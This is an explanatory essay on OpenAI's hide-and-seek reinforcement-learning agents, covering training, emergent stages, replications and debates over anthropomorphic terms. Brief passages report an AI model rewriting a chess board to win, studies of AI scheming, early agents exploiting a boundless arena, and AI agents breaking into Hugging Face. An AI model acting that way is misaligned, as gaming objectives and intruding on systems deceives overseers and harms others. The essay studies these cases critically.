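# OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents: tool use, strategy and planning, and what the evidence shows

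## The game, the agents and their training

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a study in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs act in one simulated world and learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated players ("agents") into a small arena with walls, boxes and ramps, and had them play many millions of games of hide-and-seek. The agents moved randomly at first, but later built shelters out of boxes and used ramps to get into the other team's shelters. The researchers write in their abstract that many of these strategies "require sophisticated tool use and coordination". The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2020 meeting.

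Whether the terms "tool use", "strategy" and "planning" fit the agents' behavior depends partly on how much the researchers built into the game and how much the agents had to learn by playing it.

### The rules

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps and takes place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how solid bodies push, slide and collide. An episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes and two movable ramps. The program generates the fixed walls and rooms at random, so a hiding place that worked in one episode may not exist in the next.

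For the first 96 steps (40 per cent of the episode), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. This preparation phase gives the hiders time to get away or rearrange objects. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, so a well-hidden hider is penalised when a teammate is seen. The seekers receive the opposite reward. An agent's total for the episode can therefore range from −144 to +144.

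Seekers do not have to catch or touch anyone, and distance does not affect the reward. Agents also earn nothing for moving a box, climbing a ramp or exploring a room. In its blog post on the work, OpenAI stressed that the agents had no explicit incentive to interact with objects. If a hider drags a box across a doorway, any reward for it comes later and indirectly, from the steps at which the seekers then fail to see any hiders.

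Agents also incur a penalty of −10, ten times the size of the ordinary per-step reward, if they go outside a square 18 metres wide. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts the project as a case of agents breaking their simulator, explains that the arena in the first versions had no edge, so the hiders always won by running away indefinitely. This was the best possible strategy under the hiding reward alone. The objective that the 2019 abstract calls "simple" therefore did not produce the famous behaviour by itself, because someone first had to notice this degenerate solution and add a rule to prevent it.

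### What an agent can do and perceive

At every time step, an agent simultaneously chooses how to move, whether to grab and whether to lock. It moves by pushing itself along the floor and turning about its own axis. Grabbing binds the nearest object to the agent for as long as the grab stays on. Locking freezes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

Both object actions, grabbing and locking, make the task much easier. A robot that picks up a real box has to place its fingers, judge the weight and keep its grip, whereas an agent here grabs a box with a single on/off signal. Locking has no real-world counterpart. It fixes even a light box in place, and the other team cannot move it by pushing. The agents still have to learn which object to take, where to put it and when.

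The agents also receive information about their surroundings directly, as a short list of numbers giving the position, velocity and size of each visible object and player. An agent with a camera would have to work out from pixels that something is a box, how far away it is and whether it is moving. An object or player is visible if it is within a 135-degree cone in front of the agent and nothing blocks the line of sight. The program masks everything else, so the agent has no current information about it. In addition, 30 range sensors around the agent's body measure the distance to the nearest surface, like the laser scanners on some self-driving cars.

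In *AgentGarten*, a recent remake of the game, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) let an already trained AI model play a version with one hider and one seeker who take turns. Their agents see only rendered first-person images, without coordinates. They act by writing short Python programs, and keep notes on what worked from one round of five games to the next. In the one run they describe, a hider built a shelter out of panels by the fourth round, within about twenty games, compared with the roughly 25 million episodes they cite for the 2019 agents. The researchers present this in the abstract as a large gain in learning efficiency, but in the body of the report they rightly warn against reading the two figures as a ratio. The newer agents already had a general knowledge of objects, tools and geometry from their earlier training, while the 2019 agents received exact coordinates but started with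 no knowledge at all, not even that a box can block a door.

### One cycle of training

The part of an agent that learns is its policy, a neural network. The policy takes in what the agent observes and remembers and outputs probabilities for the possible actions, from which the program draws one. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, start out random, so the agent acts randomly at first. Training adjusts the weights by repeating the same cycle many times.

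Each training cycle begins by running many copies of the game in parallel under the current policy. For every agent at every time step, the program records the observation, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward. Baker and colleagues collected this experience in windows of 160 time steps, cut each window into chunks of 10 steps, and stored the chunks in a buffer for the next update.

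The recorded rewards are a poor guide to which actions an agent should repeat. Suppose a hider pushes a box into a doorway at step 60. The reward at that step is zero whatever the hider does, because the preparation phase is still running. If the hiders are still out of sight at step 150, the push may be the reason, but each agent has taken about ninety actions since then, and any of them might also have mattered.

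Training therefore uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The program compares the reward that followed an action with the critic's estimate. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if the reward was higher than estimated and negative if it was lower. An action that helps hiders stay hidden therefore gets little credit in a layout where they nearly always stay hidden, but a lot in one where they usually lose. The critic learns alongside the policy, and each update moves its estimates closer to the rewards that the games produced.

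The default set-up uses an omniscient critic, which receives the whole state of the game, including objects and agents that the player it is evaluating cannot see. This is a fairly common technique. The critic takes no part in play and only helps to grade actions afterwards. It can therefore be discarded once training is over, and the policy continues to act on its own masked observations.

Training then uses the grades to update the policy through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed at OpenAI two years earlier and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Large updates are risky because each batch of games was played with the old policy. A naive procedure would make every action with a positive advantage more probable and every action with a negative one less probable, and would try to get as much improvement as possible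 from each batch. A large change, however, produces a policy that behaves quite differently, in situations about which the recorded games contain little. Schulman and colleagues found that several rounds of optimization on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates".

PPO limits what a single update can gain. For each recorded action, let *A* be the advantage and let *r* be the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The update then tries to increase the average, over all the recorded steps, of

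min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where "clip" holds *r* between the two limits, and ε was 0.2 in the hide-and-seek runs. Take an action that the old policy chose with probability 0.10 and that turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the total. Raising it beyond 0.12 adds nothing, so the calculation contains no push in that direction. For an action that turned out badly, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the restriction one-sided: if an update happens to make a good action much *less* probable, the unclipped term is the smaller one and the whole loss counts. Large changes of behaviour remain possible, since the next cycle measures its limits from the new probabilities, but they have to build up over many updates.

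Clipping made a large difference in the original tests of PPO. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, also in MuJoCo, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random movement, though that average was negative only because of a very poor result on one task. PPO is a general-purpose method and contains nothing specific to opponents, objects or hiding.

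In self-play, the policy being trained controls both teams. An update that improves the hiding therefore gives the seekers a harder problem in the next batch of games, even though the rules stay the same. Behaviour that used to earn the seekers reward stops earning it, and later updates favour whatever works against the new way of hiding, which in turn changes the problem for the hiders. The paper's title calls this sequence of new tasks, arising from each side's learning, an autocurriculum. Baker and colleagues divide training into six stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use by the seekers, ramp defence by the hiders, box surfing (seekers ride on top of boxes) and surf defence.

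### The network and the scale of the run

All the agents in a game share one set of weights but act separately. Each has its own observations and memory, so two hiders on the same team run the same network on different inputs and will usually do different things.

The policy first converts each object's list of numbers into a longer list, called an embedding. An attention layer then relates the objects in view to one another, much as the attention layers in transformer language models relate the words of a text. What the network computes about a box can therefore depend on the ramp next to it. The calculation excludes masked objects. The order of the objects doesn't affect the result, which suits a game where boxes are interchangeable and the number of players varies.

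The combined result passes into a 256-unit memory called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a running summary from one time step to the next. When an agent turns its back on a box, it no longer observes it. Anything the agent retains about the box must be in this summary, because the network's weights don't change during a game.

The default model is small, with 1.6 million parameters (weights), but it needed a lot of play. The default run took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames (time steps), to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence, in 34 hours. That is more than a thousand complete games every second. A person playing one game a minute without stopping would need about 250 years to play as many.

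OpenAI trained the agents on the system it had built for OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, its robot hand. It called large-scale training "critical" to the progression through the stages. The evidence is a comparison of batch sizes, the amount of experience that goes into each update. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 did not reach the fourth stage within their allotted episodes. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches drastically shortened the training time, while the number of episodes needed changed little. The smaller-batch runs might have reached the fourth stage with more time, so the threshold is a practical one.

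OpenAI did not disclose how much hardware it used for the 34 hours of training, as Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) complain in *SRL*. They built their own training system and repeated the experiment with the same game settings, network and PPO settings. One of them, Yi Wu, is also an author of the 2019 paper, so the repetition was not fully independent, though it ran on different software. The other publicly available systems they tried could not handle the task, which they say needs about 320,000 time steps of play in a single batch. Agents trained on their system reached the fourth stage up to three times faster than OpenAI's when ordinary processors ran the policy, and up to five times faster when graphics chips did. Their largest run, on a harder version with an arena double the size, used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end graphics chips.

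Mei and colleagues found that the number of episodes needed for training depends on the machinery as well as on the game and the learning method. Their fastest configuration also needed fewer episodes, which they attributed to network delays and out-of-date data disturbing the updates less. The figure of 132.3 million episodes therefore partly reflects the computers OpenAI used in 2019.

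## What was claimed, and what each kind of claim requires

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and his colleagues describe their agents in words usually reserved for people and clever animals. They write that agents "intentionally" change their environment, both in the introduction and in their account of the behaviour that emerged. They also describe strategies, counter-strategies and tool use. After training, they gave the agents five extra tasks, which they call "intelligence tests", and they connect one of these with object permanence, an infant's understanding that a hidden thing still exists.

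In its blog post, OpenAI made stronger claims about the future than about the agents it had trained. It wrote that competition of this kind "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". In 2019, the technology news site Tech Monitor quoted a similar sentence from the post, in which OpenAI said it thought richer environments could lead to "extremely complex and human-relevant behavior".

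The researchers don't seem to credit their agents with planning anywhere. The words "plan" and "planning" do not seem to occur in the paper or in the text of the blog post, and "foresight" appears only in the title of a work they cite. The word came from a reporter, who wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (November 2019) that when an opponent's strategy works, you have to find "a new, better plan". That sentence is about anyone who played the game as a child, but the next paragraph opens with "So it went with hide-and-seek" and applies the description to the agents. Other press accounts added claims of cheating and broken physics. Planning is easy to read into the agents' behavior because a person who changes something intentionally usually has a result in mind beforehand.

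Two of the researchers were guarded when the same reporter interviewed them. Igor Mordatch said the behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was "not actually clear" whether the agents organise their knowledge as humans do. Baker went further and called the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Baker and colleagues also express reservations in the paper, where they present the work as a "proof of concept" and concede that hide-and-seek training gave no drastic advantage on the intelligence tests, perhaps because the agents' skills are "entangled" and hard to adapt.

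Baker also told *Quanta*, "When one side learns a skill, it's like it mutates," and said the side keeps the mutation because it helps. This analogy fits poorly with "intentionally", because mutations have no aim. It is also loose, because PPO adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher reward, rather than changing the weights at random and keeping the changes that help. But it does describe how a behaviour can arise by chance, persist because it works, and look purposeful to someone who didn't see it develop.

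### One locked ramp

*Quanta*'s reporter wrote that the hiders "retaliated" against the seekers by dragging a ramp to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking it there. Calling this retaliation involves three claims, about behaviour, function and mechanism, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about behaviour is only that the hider moved the ramp and locked it. A recording can show that this happened once, but not that hiders do it regularly, because the program draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, and almost any short sequence will turn up somewhere in hundreds of millions of episodes. To show that hiders do it regularly, we need to measure how often they lock ramps across many random layouts, compare that with how often they did so earlier in training, and check whether the same thing happens when someone trains new agents from scratch.

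The claim about function is that locking the ramps keeps seekers out of the shelter. Testing it requires interfering with the game, for instance by having the program secretly undo every ramp lock. If the seekers then find the hiders more often, locking has the claimed effect. A stronger claim is that hiders lock ramps *because* of this effect, meaning that training would not have produced the habit without it. Testing this requires training new agents in a game where ramps are useless to seekers. If those hiders still lock ramps, they might be locking whatever is within reach, and "defence" would be the wrong word for it.

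The claim about mechanism concerns what inside the agent produced the act. The hider may have represented a seeker climbing the ramp, compared that future with one in which the ramp was locked, and chosen the better one. This would be decision-time planning. Or the trained weights may turn "ramp nearby, seekers still frozen" into a high probability of grabbing and locking the ramp, without representing any future. This would be a learned response. The ramp gets locked either way, so more footage of locked ramps can't show which explanation is right.

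Two sorts of evidence could help distinguish planning from a learned response. The first comes from testing the agents, without further training, in a new situation where the two accounts predict different behavior. For example, if the ramp were behind a wall where no seeker could reach it, a planner would have no reason to spend time on it, while an agent with a learned response might lock it anyway. The second comes from looking inside the network for a representation of the seeker's future position, altering it, and seeing whether the hider's choice changes. Neither is decisive alone. An agent that plans with a wrong model of the physics will also act foolishly in a new setting, and an agent with a broad enough learned response will sometimes act sensibly.

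Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised a related question with *Quanta*, asking whether such work aims to train agents for "one particular niche", as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. A record of what the agents do inside their niche, however rich, doesn't show whether they can solve unfamiliar problems.

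"Intentionally" could mean "not by accident", which is a claim about function that the right ablations could support. It could also mean that the agent anticipated the outcome and acted to bring it about. That is a claim about mechanism, and the videos and the statistics on object movement are the wrong kind of evidence for it. The transfer tests come closer, since OpenAI proposed them as a measure of "representation quality or skill".

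### Warnings from psychology and computer science

Researchers studying animal behaviour faced the same problem. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well. Applied to the locked ramp, this rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the hider foresaw an attack.

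Morgan's canon is a good rule about where to start, but it can't replace the tests. Reward shaped the agents, so a "lower" explanation is available for everything they do. But that explanation covers how the policy came about, not what it now computes, and training by reward could in principle produce a network that plans. It also isn't obvious which account is simpler. In a small network, storing a separate response for each of many thousands of layouts may be more complicated than having a rough general model of who can climb what.

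Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint about his own colleagues. In 1976 he wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". One of the bad habits he ridiculed was the "wishful mnemonic". In a later summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine explains this as naming part of a program after what its author would like it to do. A programmer who calls a routine "understand" is assuming something that should be tested by experiment. McDermott admitted that he had the habit too.

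The hide-and-seek work uses many such names, some more wishful than others. "Lock" is harmless, since the rules define exactly what locking does. Calling the fourth stage "ramp defence" already attributes a function to the behaviour, and calling a task an "intelligence test" assumes that it measures intelligence. A fair check is to replace the name with a neutral label and see how much of the claim remains. "Agents pre-trained on hide-and-seek learned task C somewhat faster" is still a result, but a less newsworthy one. The pictures have a similar effect to the names. The programmers gave the agents oversize heads, wide smiles and bright eyes, partly to make them easy to watch.

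A year before the hide-and-seek paper came out, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, brought the complaint up to date. Three of their points bear on this case:

- Researchers present speculation as if it were explanation.
- They report a gain without the ablations that would show where it came from.
- They choose technical terms with a suggestive everyday meaning, "sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them".

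Under the last of these, Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "thinking" and "attention", which combine several meanings. Two papers that use the same word can then seem to discuss the same thing when they don't. Lipton and Steinhardt list examples from their own work, and they ask authors to qualify such language but don't want to ban it.

By these standards, the hide-and-seek researchers did fairly well on ablations. They also marked some of their speculation, introducing the idea of entangled skills with "we believe". They are weakest in their wording. OpenAI says of the hide-and-seek agent, whose results on the transfer tasks were mixed, that "from viewing its behavior, we know it has the latent skill" to build shelters by moving objects precisely. In the same sentence, OpenAI concedes that the agent cannot use this skill in other contexts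 after a small amount of further training. When we say a carpenter has the skill of making a straight cut, we mean, among other things, that she can do it in somebody else's workshop. Without that part of its meaning, "skill" tells us only that the agent builds shelters in hide-and-seek, which we had already seen.

Such warnings have not changed the field's habits much. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, reviewed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are widespread and increasingly common in work on large language models. They grant that the terms are often useful but worry that the assumptions behind them keep researchers from trying other approaches.

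### The case for ordinary words

Not everyone thinks that describing a system in mental terms requires evidence about its internal workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may take the "intentional stance" towards anything whose behaviour it helps us predict. This means attributing to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever would be rational given them. Dennett thought that if these predictions hold across a wide range of cases, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has beliefs.

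On this view, there is a good argument for attributing wants and expectations to the hider. The short description "It wants to stay out of sight, and it expects seekers to use ramps" lets people predict what trained hiders will do in many layouts that are new to them, which no one could do by reading 1.6 million weights.

But the stance is justified only if it predicts behavior, so it can fail. A creature that wanted shelter and knew how to build one should be able to do so in a slightly different task, and OpenAI reported that its agents could not transfer the skill with only a little retraining. Dennett's test therefore requires the same experiments as Morgan's. Broad success would be enough for Dennett to justify the word, but a strict reader of Morgan would still want to rule out a simpler cause.

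Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on animal and machine minds, raises a different objection, that critics often hold machines to a standard that humans fail. One such standard is that a hider must have pictured the seeker's attack before we can call its act intentional. People lock their front doors every night out of habit, without picturing a burglar, and we still say they do it on purpose. Acting from habit therefore can't disqualify the hider's act from being intentional.

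I think this objection shows that we shouldn't require a mental picture on every occasion. But it supports the case for the hider less than it might seem to, because the person at the door has other abilities besides her habit. If she learns that the lock is broken, she will wedge a chair under the handle. A fair comparison would change the circumstances in the same way for people and agents, and judge both by what they do next.

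### What happened with the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a field settles such questions by informal observation. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as the invention of a new phrase. She might equally have been making one sign for the water and another for the bird. Researchers could not tell which without knowing how often Washoe produced meaningless combinations, and at the time they had not worked out that baseline.

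The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee he had named Nim Chimpsky could use language. After hours of reviewing the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without knowing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. This fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim signed energetically until he got a treat. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

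Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same faults in recent studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and exaggerated description. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, but a model that was just following instructions would also do this. In another, on cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included moves that were only unexpected, which may just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.

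Their argument about deception has the same structure as the argument over the ramp. To deceive, an agent must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. The false statement is behaviour, and the private picture is mechanism. They advise caution with the word "deception" where an experiment can't establish the private picture. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they concede that the analogy with chimpanzees fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving fast and chimpanzees were not.

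The dispute over describing AI agents in human terms resurfaced in September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth compares agents following their code to water running downhill, while Alex Mallen of Redwood Research finds it "extremely hard" to describe the incident without human terms.

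In the hide-and-seek study, Baker and colleagues avoided the worst of the ape researchers' mistakes. No trainer stood beside the agents giving unconscious cues, and the researchers could run the game as often as they liked, count what happened, and change one rule at a time. They did less well on theory, because they never set out what a hider would do differently if it locked ramps unintentionally.

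## Strategy: are the six stages real, and whose are they?

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues describe training as "six distinct rounds of strategy and counter-strategy". This implies that play changed in distinct steps and that each step was one side's response to the other. The evidence for distinct steps is good for the first four stages and weaker for the last two. The training process did produce responses to the opponent's strategies, but nobody has shown that any single agent did.

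### When each stage began

| Stage | What the agents began to do | Episodes of training by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building | about 110 million |
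| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders also lock the boxes they aren't using | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine, which also puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The others come from the paper.

All these starting points are approximate. According to the paper's text, fort building began at 25 million episodes, ramp use 75 million later and ramp defence 10 million after that, at 110 million. Yet the default run in the batch-size test, as noted earlier, took 132.3 million to reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps one figure marks the first games in which hiders secured the ramps and the other marks the point at which they did so reliably, or separate runs differed. The gap of 22 million episodes is about twice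 the length of the ramp-use stage, so the table is a better guide to the order of events than to their timing.

The stages are also unevenly spaced. Hiders needed about 10 million episodes to learn to deal with ramps, and then no new stage appeared for some 270 million, well over half of the training up to surf defence. Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defence, the fourth stage, would be the last. If they had stopped training at 300 million episodes, the paper would have described only four stages. They now think the game probably won't produce more than six, because its range of possible strategies is limited. That may well be right, but their earlier prediction was wrong.

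### How the researchers told the stages apart

Baker and colleagues defined the stages by watching games and naming the behaviour that had become typical, rather than applying a formula. To track that behaviour, they measured the largest movement of any box or ramp, both over the whole game and during the preparation phase alone, and counted how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end of each. They trained the agents three times from different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the chance events in the games, and drew one set of stage boundaries over the average of the three runs.

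The counts changed roughly as one would expect from the names of the stages. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked far more boxes during the preparation phase. When seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. Boxes moved slightly more after the preparation phase once seekers learned box surfing, and hiders locked more boxes during preparation once they learned surf defence.

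This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about behaviour, but it is stronger for some stages than for others. Locked boxes increase with both fort building and surf defence, so telling the two apart requires looking at which boxes the hiders lock. The slight rise in box movement is weaker evidence still for box surfing, since seekers dragging boxes around for no reason would also produce it. Baker and colleagues concede that their movement figures don't show direction. Identifying box surfing therefore depends mostly on the recordings. A seeker riding a box across the arena is hard to mistake for anything else, but a recording doesn't show how often it happened.

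One of their side experiments is a better check because it measured what the behaviour achieved. They placed food in the middle of the arena and gave hiders extra reward for eating it, but only after the preparation phase and while every hider was out of sight. The first four stages appeared again, and the amount of food eaten changed with them. It fell while the seekers were getting better at chasing, rose once the hiders could build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. Counts of moved boxes could change for many reasons, but eating safely is close to what a fort is supposed to make possible.

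A simpler version of the game also provides some evidence about function. In this "quadrant" arena, the interior walls always form one room in a corner, and only its one or two doors change position. Agents can lock boxes there, but not ramps. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room and then block the doors with boxes. If ramp defence in the main game were only a habit of locking whatever was nearby, it is hard to see why training would have produced a different action with the same effect when ramps could not be locked. This is weaker evidence than the test with useless ramps described earlier, but it makes "defence" a reasonable name.

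### A defence that didn't stop the losses

The hiders' "surf defence" seems not to have fully solved the problem of surfing seekers. According to a footnote in the paper, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the spare boxes. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have enough time to lock all of them. An episode can contain nine boxes, and the preparation phase lasts only 96 steps. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more, which is much less than two or three times as many.

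The defence may have helped the hiders even though their reward fell. Both sides were still learning, so the seekers may have been improving faster than the hiders, and without the locking the hiders might have lost even more. One could test this with cross-play, which matches policies from different points in training, by playing hiders from before and after the change against the same fixed seekers. Baker and colleagues don't report any cross-play for surf defence, so the evidence supports little more than calling it a "partial response".

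A counter-strategy can also appear without winning, as it did in another version of the game. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, trained two hiders and one seeker in a quadrant arena with one box and one ramp, in episodes of 80 steps. The hiders' average reward per episode was about −20 while they could only run away, and about 30 once they could block the door. When the seeker learned to use the ramp, the hiders' reward fell only to about 25. The seeker had regained a tenth of what it lost when the hiders learned to block the door, and the hiders were still comfortably ahead. Their reward rose to about 40 after they learned to secure the ramp.

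So a new stage means that a behaviour has become typical. The side using it may still be behind, and its results may even still be getting worse.

### What the stages depend on

Baker and colleagues changed parts of the system to see how far training would still progress. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp defence, while runs with larger batches did. These figures count chunks of ten time steps, so the smallest batch that worked, 32,000, matches the 320,000 steps that Mei and colleagues later found necessary.

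A likely reason is that useful sequences of actions are rare at first. A seeker gains nothing until it has fetched a ramp, dragged it to the right wall, climbed it and jumped, and agents that act mostly at random will seldom do all this. In a small batch, the few successes are lost among the chance results of the other games. A bigger batch averages out these chance results, leaving a clearer signal about what helped. If this is right, whether the seekers discover ramps depends partly on how many games the program averages over before it changes the weights, which is a training setting and not an ability of the seekers.

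Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the amount of play needed. With a masked critic and the same computing budget, agents got no further than using ramps. Agents with separate weights, rather than one shared network, still went through all six stages but needed more games.

The most interesting of these tests concerns randomness. Baker and colleagues write that the progression is "fairly robust" as long as the program randomises the environment, and that fewer stages appear as they reduce the randomisation. They base this on seven settings, all with the same batch size:

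| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
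| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The walls themselves would explain the pattern at least as well as the amount of variation does. All three settings with walls reached six stages, and none of the four without walls got beyond four. When there were walls, fixing the team size and the number and shape of the boxes did not change the number of stages. Removing the walls did, but that takes away both a source of variation and the ready-made sides that hiders use for their forts. In the paper's example of ramp use, the fort consists of two boxes and a wall. In an open arena, the hiders have to make every side out of boxes in the same 96 steps.

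Separating the two explanations would require a setting whose walls stay in the same place in every episode, and the table has none. The quadrant arena comes close because its interior walls are fixed. Agents trained there went through four stages, so those stages don't require random interior walls. The arena can't be used to separate the explanations for the last two stages, because it has only two boxes, which the hiders need for the doors, and the hiders can take the only ramp inside with them.

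Among the settings without walls, having more hiders seems to have helped. Teams of one to three agents reached four stages, while single agents reached only two. Baker and colleagues treat the single-agent setting as a case of reduced randomness, but a lone hider also has more work to do. Another food experiment suggests that the amount of work matters. It used an arena without outer walls, always with three hiders, two seekers and eight elongated boxes, and the food reappeared at unpredictable spots within a central square. The hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the researchers enlarged the square from a fifth to a quarter of the arena's width, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A fixed team could therefore build a large shelter without walls, up to a limit that labour and time seem to have set.

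The bottom row of the table also fits the randomness explanation poorly. It describes the least random setting, yet it lacks the note about moving shields, which Baker and colleagues consider a less sophisticated strategy. Presumably the hiders there built ordinary forts. The table does support the narrower conclusion that the progression still occurs despite large changes in the number of players and boxes if the arena has walls.

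The researchers counted a single hider facing seven boxes as having reached surf defence, although they say a lone hider often can't lock all the boxes in time.

### Which stages recur when others rebuild the game

The repetition by Mei and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to the original, and it produced the first four stages. Mei and colleagues call the second stage "box lock" instead of "fort building" and the fourth "ramp lock" instead of "ramp defence". Their names describe what the agents do without saying why. They also used a double-size arena, where hiders have to search further for objects in the same preparation time, and tracked progress by counting the ramps locked during preparation. Agents reached the ramp-lock stage there too, but it took almost twice as long with the same computing resources.

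Chen and colleagues also obtained all four stages in their small arena, both with ordinary self-play and with their own method, which needed half as much play. Their agents see the entire game state, so the four stages don't depend on agents having a limited view. Yi Wu, a member of the original team, also co-authored this paper.

The faster method also helps explain why a stage takes so long to begin. Normally every training game starts from the beginning. Chen and colleagues had the program save situations from earlier games and start many new games from those where its estimates of future reward were changing fast or uncertain. In the fort-building stage, it often chose situations with the hiders already inside the room, and in the ramp-use stage, ones with the seeker already close to the walls.

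They explain the benefit with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player gets a reward only for winning *n* rounds in a row, and any loss or draw ends the game. A player choosing at random succeeds once in 3ⁿ attempts, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If the program can restart the game from the latest round reached, each further round takes three tries on average, so the player reaches the tenth round after about 27 tries. The chance of winning each round is the same, but the player no longer has to win the earlier rounds again after a loss or draw.

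Fetching and climbing a ramp is a similar chain of steps. Better starting positions halve the amount of play needed, which suggests that ramp use took 75 million episodes to appear largely because seekers were rarely in the right place with the right object. Their eventual success looks like an invention to an observer.

A third project, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023), changed most of the original setup despite its title. The agents became flying drones, and the ramps were left out because a drone can fly over a wall. Hiders received a reward for each door or window they closed with a movable prop. Hiders and seekers were trained separately, with different algorithms, and the hiders went through four levels of increasing difficulty.

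Only running and chasing, and fort building, clearly recurred. Kamal and colleagues count ramp use as "satisfied" because seekers learned to fly up through windows, which is a generous reading. When they later trained the seekers against hiders who could build forts, the seekers' reward dropped steeply and no counter-strategy appeared. They also claim that their hiders learned to shelter after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure is in episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. Correcting the error would make their system look even faster, but the comparison would mean little because OpenAI's hiders, unlike theirs, got no reward for closing a door. Kamal and colleagues replicated the behaviour by rewarding it directly and designing the curriculum by hand, whereas the original claim was that competition makes both unnecessary.

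The first four stages have support from several implementations, but none of these rebuilds reports box surfing or surf defence, so the evidence for the last two stages comes from OpenAI's own runs. The missing reports aren't evidence against those stages, because Mei and colleagues measured progress only up to ramp locking, and surfing took OpenAI's agents more than three times as many episodes as ramp locking did.

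### Two senses of "strategy"

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that could arise. A trained policy fits this definition, and so does an untrained one that acts at random. Researchers usually use the word slightly more narrowly, to mean a regular pattern of play that works against a certain kind of opponent. The hide-and-seek agents clearly have strategies in this narrower sense. The object counts and the rebuilds are evidence for them, and we can use the word without knowing anything about the agents' inner workings.

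In everyday speech, a strategy is a course of action that somebody adopts, often in response to an opponent. For example, a general might see that the enemy has cavalry and change his strategy by ordering his men to dig ditches, in which case the same person notices the problem and responds to it.

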